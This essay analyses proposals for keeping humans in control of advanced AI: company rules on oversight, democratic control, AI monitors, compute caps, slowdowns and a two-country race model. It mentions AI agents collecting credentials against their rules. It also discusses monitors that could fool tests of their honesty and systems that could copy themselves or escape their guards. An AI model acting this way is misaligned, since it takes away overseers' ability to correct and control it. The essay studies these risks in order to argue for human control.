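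Amodei called the charge absurd. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks. That is slightly unfair, because in his post, which NDTV Profit reproduced, he defended his earlier remarks about autonomous weapons. He pointed out that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let its existing models be used for them. He did not explain his remarks about life-critical decisions or resources. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

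Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found Amodei's denial consistent with everything else he knew Amodei had said in public. The closest he could find to contrary evidence was a company slide from 2023, which was not in Amodei's own words. Mowshowitz also reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the "silent consensus".

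An old slide and statements from unnamed employees are weak evidence of what a chief executive wants. His sincerity may also matter less than it seems, since a company that wanted humans in charge could still build machines that nobody could direct.

### What the companies' rules require

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, this takes priority over Claude's own ethical judgement during the current period of AI development. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse it, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid retraining or shutdown. It must also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Anthropic writes in the constitution that it expects AI systems to become more independent as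 trust in them grows. It considers giving them irrevocable power a much larger step, one that calls for extreme caution and that people should avoid for now if they can.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec establish a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank developers' instructions, which outrank users' instructions. They prohibit models from adopting goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power and credentials. They also state that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped.

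In the off-switch game, a robot that trusts its own judgement more than its overseers' has a reason to override them. Ranking oversight above the model's judgement is meant to solve this problem. A model that followed Anthropic's rule would accept correction even when it was sure the correction was a mistake. But training may not instil the rule. OpenAI's agents collected credentials during the attack on Hugging Face, although the company's Model Spec forbids this. Companies can also rewrite their rules. Anthropic's covers only the present period and leaves open whether to hand control to AI later.

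### Democratic control

Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei in November who had elected him and Altman. "No one," he answered, adding that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate democratic process would first decide whether to build such a technology at all. Anthropic once convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution but decided itself what to do with their advice, an arrangement *Obsolete* compares to market research.

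Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) argues that frightened voters would block almost every advance, and that customers already steer AI through what they buy. Customers do influence products, but losing control of AI would also harm people who had bought nothing. And a country can vote on one exceptionally dangerous technology without voting on every invention, as many countries have done with nuclear power.

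Arthur Sidney, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), argues that human control is meaningful only if a responsible person or body receives the relevant information, has authority over the decision, has the technical means to intervene, and keeps all of these as systems and suppliers change. A regulator would not meet these conditions if it learned of a dangerous training run from the newspapers, or if it could fine a company but not stop its computers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated, which would provide some of the necessary information.

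Legislatures are also slow. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every six months, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to systems that can handle tasks 16 times as long as when the bill was introduced. Amodei gave this slowness as his reason for not yet letting representative bodies contribute to Claude's constitution. A legislature could instead create a standing regulator with the power to halt a project before holding hearings. The regulator would need protection from AI companies' lobbying, and its staff would need to understand systems that few people outside those companies have seen.

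Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine several elected governments overseeing the technology jointly, since one government might abuse it as easily as one company. Much would depend on how many of them had to agree to stop a project. Suppose three governments each recognise a dangerous project 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another. If any one of them can stop it, they stop 97 per cent of dangerous projects, but if all three must agree, they stop only 34 per cent. If each also objects independently to a fifth of safe projects, perhaps to protect its own companies, giving each a veto would block about half of all safe projects, while requiring all three to agree would block fewer than one in a hundred. Governments that feared catastrophe more than delay would choose the veto, but they would have to persuade the country with the leading companies to accept it.

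### Trustworthy AI as a guard

The computer scientist Boaz Barak also wants humans to keep control, but expects them to need AI to do so. As Mowshowitz summarises his plan, AI systems would monitor other AI systems, and aligned ones would stay ahead of misaligned ones. People would use that lead to keep the misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. On the current path, however, Barak expects people to lose control quickly.

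Untrusted AI systems could become dangerous even if trusted ones stay ahead of them. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at a capability of 100, the best trusted systems are at 80 and the best untrusted ones are at 60. If both double every year, the trusted systems keep their lead, but the untrusted ones pass 100 in about nine months. The plan then needs either a cap on progress or defences that raise the threshold for danger as fast as capabilities grow. Trusted systems could probably do this for software, by finding and repairing flaws before attackers exploit them. It would be harder for engineered diseases, since a laboratory can release one in a day while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Barak accepts that a cap would be necessary, and Mowshowitz says he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

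Every company with a powerful system would have to take part, because a single unmonitored system could cross the danger level. People would also have to check the monitors. They could plant 200 known violations and count how many were reported, but a dishonest monitor that recognised the test would report them all. If humans saw only what the monitors chose to show them, they would be like Asimov's officials, formally in charge of machines whose account of the world they could not verify. Barak's plan keeps humans in charge only if they can still direct the monitors and do without any one of them.

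### Many systems serving many people

Another way to avoid a single ruler is to spread powerful AI widely, so that each person or organisation has systems that serve them and nobody can dominate the rest. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wants something like this, within limits. He thinks human institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs, and that the greatest long-run danger is a state that no longer needs its people as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. His model is the American founders, who tried to make centres of power check one another rather than simply disperse power.

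He rejects complete decentralisation because it would let any malicious person harm millions. Suppose 100 million people have an AI system that could help design a plague, and one in 10 million would use it for that. If each of those ten people had a 5 per cent chance of success in a year, the chance of at least one engineered plague that year would be 40 per cent. If better defences cut each person's chance to 0.5 per cent, the yearly risk would fall to about 5 per cent, which is still far too high.

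Ball therefore allows some collective action against a small class of serious risks. He also proposes that when an AI system does something that could seriously hurt bystanders, authorities should be able to trace the action to a responsible person or an organisation under human control. This would help victims sue and discourage owners from letting dangerous systems loose. Tracing could fail if owners hid behind shell companies, or if a system copied itself beyond its owner's control. The proposal also conflicts with his principle that people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings.

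Limits on dangerous systems can concentrate power too. The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, criticised a lecture by Dean Ball in *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. The article describes him as willing to restrict some knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalise the industry. It objects that this would create a monopoly, probably one that included his own employer. If the account is accurate, the lecture is in tension with Ball's August principle that the law should strengthen individuals and small organisations. Anyone who wants both to limit dangerous systems and to strengthen individuals faces this tension, because restricting the technology so that fewer people can build a plague also leaves fewer people able to resist those who control it.

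Equal access to AI would not stop people from handing over decisions, because competing owners would still gain speed by letting their systems act without approval. Even if every AI assistant were loyal to its owner, machines could gradually come to govern without any owner wanting it, unless the law required everyone to get human approval for some decisions.

### Slower development

Each of these plans would be easier with more time. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and in a second essay committed Anthropic to a trial. Häggström (2026) quotes the terms in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.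 Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September. If that figure is right, recursive self-improvement is already well under way.

Häggström compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down instead of stopping. He considers a 14-day waiting period almost worthless. If six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total 84 days. Amodei calls the waiting period a first small step, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that the essay also sets out five parts that legislation should contain.

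Whether a delay is long enough depends on what people need to do in that time. Suppose researchers need 36 months to learn how to check a superintelligence's aims, and at the current pace one would be built in 18. Adding 84 days would give them less than 21 months, while halving the pace would give them the full 36. Those 36 months would be enough only if safety research didn't slow down too, but researchers who study a new kind of deception may have to wait for a model capable of it.

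One advantage of a short wait is that a company can manage it alone. If Anthropic led its rivals by six months and trained three such models a year, it would lose at most 42 days of its lead each year by waiting. Halving its pace would use up the lead within a year if its rivals did not slow down. A serious slowdown therefore requires the other leading companies to join, and some way for each to see that the others are complying. Fithian goes further and wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates with China.

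### No superintelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people should not build superintelligence until they know how to do so safely and humanity as a whole has decided to. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He calls systems with only one or two of these properties "Tool AI" and thinks they could deliver most of what people want from AI, including new medicines. For example, a program that designs proteins better than any chemist is intelligent but narrow, and an assistant that asks before every step is general but not autonomous.

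He proposes four measures:

- Companies would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI systems.
- Governments would cap both amounts, partly through security features built into the chips.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that victims would not have to prove negligence, while makers of safer systems would have some protection from lawsuits.
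- The most capable systems would need guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed or released them.

The plan depends on only a handful of companies making the specialised chips. Governments could enforce the caps through those companies without inspecting every office in the world, but the companies and the governments that regulate them would have to cooperate.

A cap on computing power would become less effective as training methods improved. Suppose training a forbidden system takes 1,000 units of computing power today and the cap is 100. If researchers halve the requirement each year, the system fits under the cap during the fourth year, and after ten years it takes about one unit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap until it restricted ordinary uses, or else restrict research into better methods. The line between a tool and an agent is also easy to cross,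 because a user could make a capable assistant autonomous by removing the step at which it asks permission. Strict liability would deter investors from financing a system likely to cause ordinary damage, but it would do little to deter them from risking a disaster that left nobody alive to sue.

In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new agency to oversee the technology. Some critics think the bill targets the wrong danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming and says the risk lies with authoritarians who control the technology. Even if she is wrong about superintelligence, she may be right about authoritarians, because banning it would still leave governments with tools for surveillance and automated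 policing.

### A race between two countries

The usual objection to slowing down or stopping is that China, or the United States, would carry on. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, examine when stopping would be in a country's own interest.

Two countries each choose to race or to pause. Building superintelligence first and safely is worth 1, and coming second is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A country that pauses takes every precaution. One that races accepts a 15 per cent chance that its system, if it wins, escapes control, which costs both countries C. A country's expected payoff is

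P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C].

Here s₁ is the country's own level of safety and s₂ is its rival's. Each is 1 if that country pauses and 0.85 if it races. The chance of winning depends on which country is more capable, on who races, and on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. When σ is low, a country with a small advantage usually wins.

Suppose the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and σ is 0.1. Racing against a rival that pauses then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If C is 1, so that losing control is as bad as winning is good, the payoff from doing so is about 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57. The table gives one country's payoff in each case:

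| This country | Its rival | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better for each country whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28 instead of 0.50. When C is 4, each does best to copy the other. A country should then pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31 per cent likely to pause, and inspections that made cheating visible could give it that much confidence. When C is 10, pausing is better even against a rival that races.

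In this setting, the race becomes a problem of trust when C reaches about 1.6, and at about 8.9 pausing becomes the best choice whatever the other side does. Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. They would be about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning. Doubling the uncertainty instead would lower them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners would then be less likely to decide the race.

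If one country is far enough ahead that it would win 90 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused, it pauses once C exceeds about 1.0, whatever its rival does. The weaker country has less to lose from gambling, so it pauses only when C exceeds about 3.7. Between those values the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.7 both pause, without needing to trust each other. A clear lead can therefore make a moratorium easier to reach than near-equality does, if both governments fear losing control enough.

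Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the safety institutes that governments have founded since, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites further support, a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. But a government can sign a declaration and still want to win. The researchers were also estimating how likely a disaster is, whereas C measures how much a government would mind one. Roussel and colleagues conclude that competition still dominates.

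The moratorium in this model is also mild. When both countries pause, each expects 0.50 because one of them still builds superintelligence safely in the end. Under a lasting ban, neither would win anything. If each valued that outcome at 0, a country would respect the ban only if C were above 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, instead of 1.6. The model therefore supports a careful delay better than a permanent ban. It also leaves out third countries, repeated decisions and domestic politics. For example, a president facing an election in two years may care more about a lead this year than about a disaster after leaving office.

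### Mowshowitz's challenge

In *AI #195*, a November issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz invited any AI company with a better plan to tell him about it. By December he had concluded that the companies had none. He wrote that they know people do not want a handover, so they talk about democracy and hope that wiser machines will help to work out the rest. He knows of only one alternative less bad than a handover, which is not building superintelligence. He thinks the others either involve something worse or are so unstable that they would collapse.

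Much of this holds up when we examine the mechanisms. Barak's guards need a cap that nobody knows how to set, widely shared AI still gives each owner a reason to delegate more, and democratic control needs institutions that can act before the technology changes. All three become harder to sustain as machines become increasingly more capable than the people who are supposed to direct them.

But a ban on building superintelligence is unstable too. If it had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 67 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 100. Its supporters can rightly answer that 20 years would be extremely useful. Defenders of slower development or AI guards can say the same, since a temporary arrangement need only last until people can replace it with a better one. The important question is whether people could try again if the arrangement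 failed. They may be able to after an agreement to slow down breaks, but probably not after a superintelligence escapes its guards.

The best reply to Mowshowitz combines Aguirre's plan with Barak's. If the world could enforce Aguirre's caps, it could also raise them in small steps, stopping at each one to test whether monitors still caught planted violations and whether regulators could still shut a system down. This would add the limit on progress that Barak's plan lacks. Mowshowitz could object that companies and governments would press for every increase, and that one step too far might be irreversible. Anyone who makes this reply also concedes a good deal to him, because the combined plan works only if people first gain the power to stop AI progress.

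His challenge has less force against ordinary delegation. He agrees that people will give AI systems some decisions, citing his own use of Claude to write software, a program he can close whenever he likes. A city could likewise let AI draft its budget and remain able to stop, as long as it kept enough staff to write one without it.
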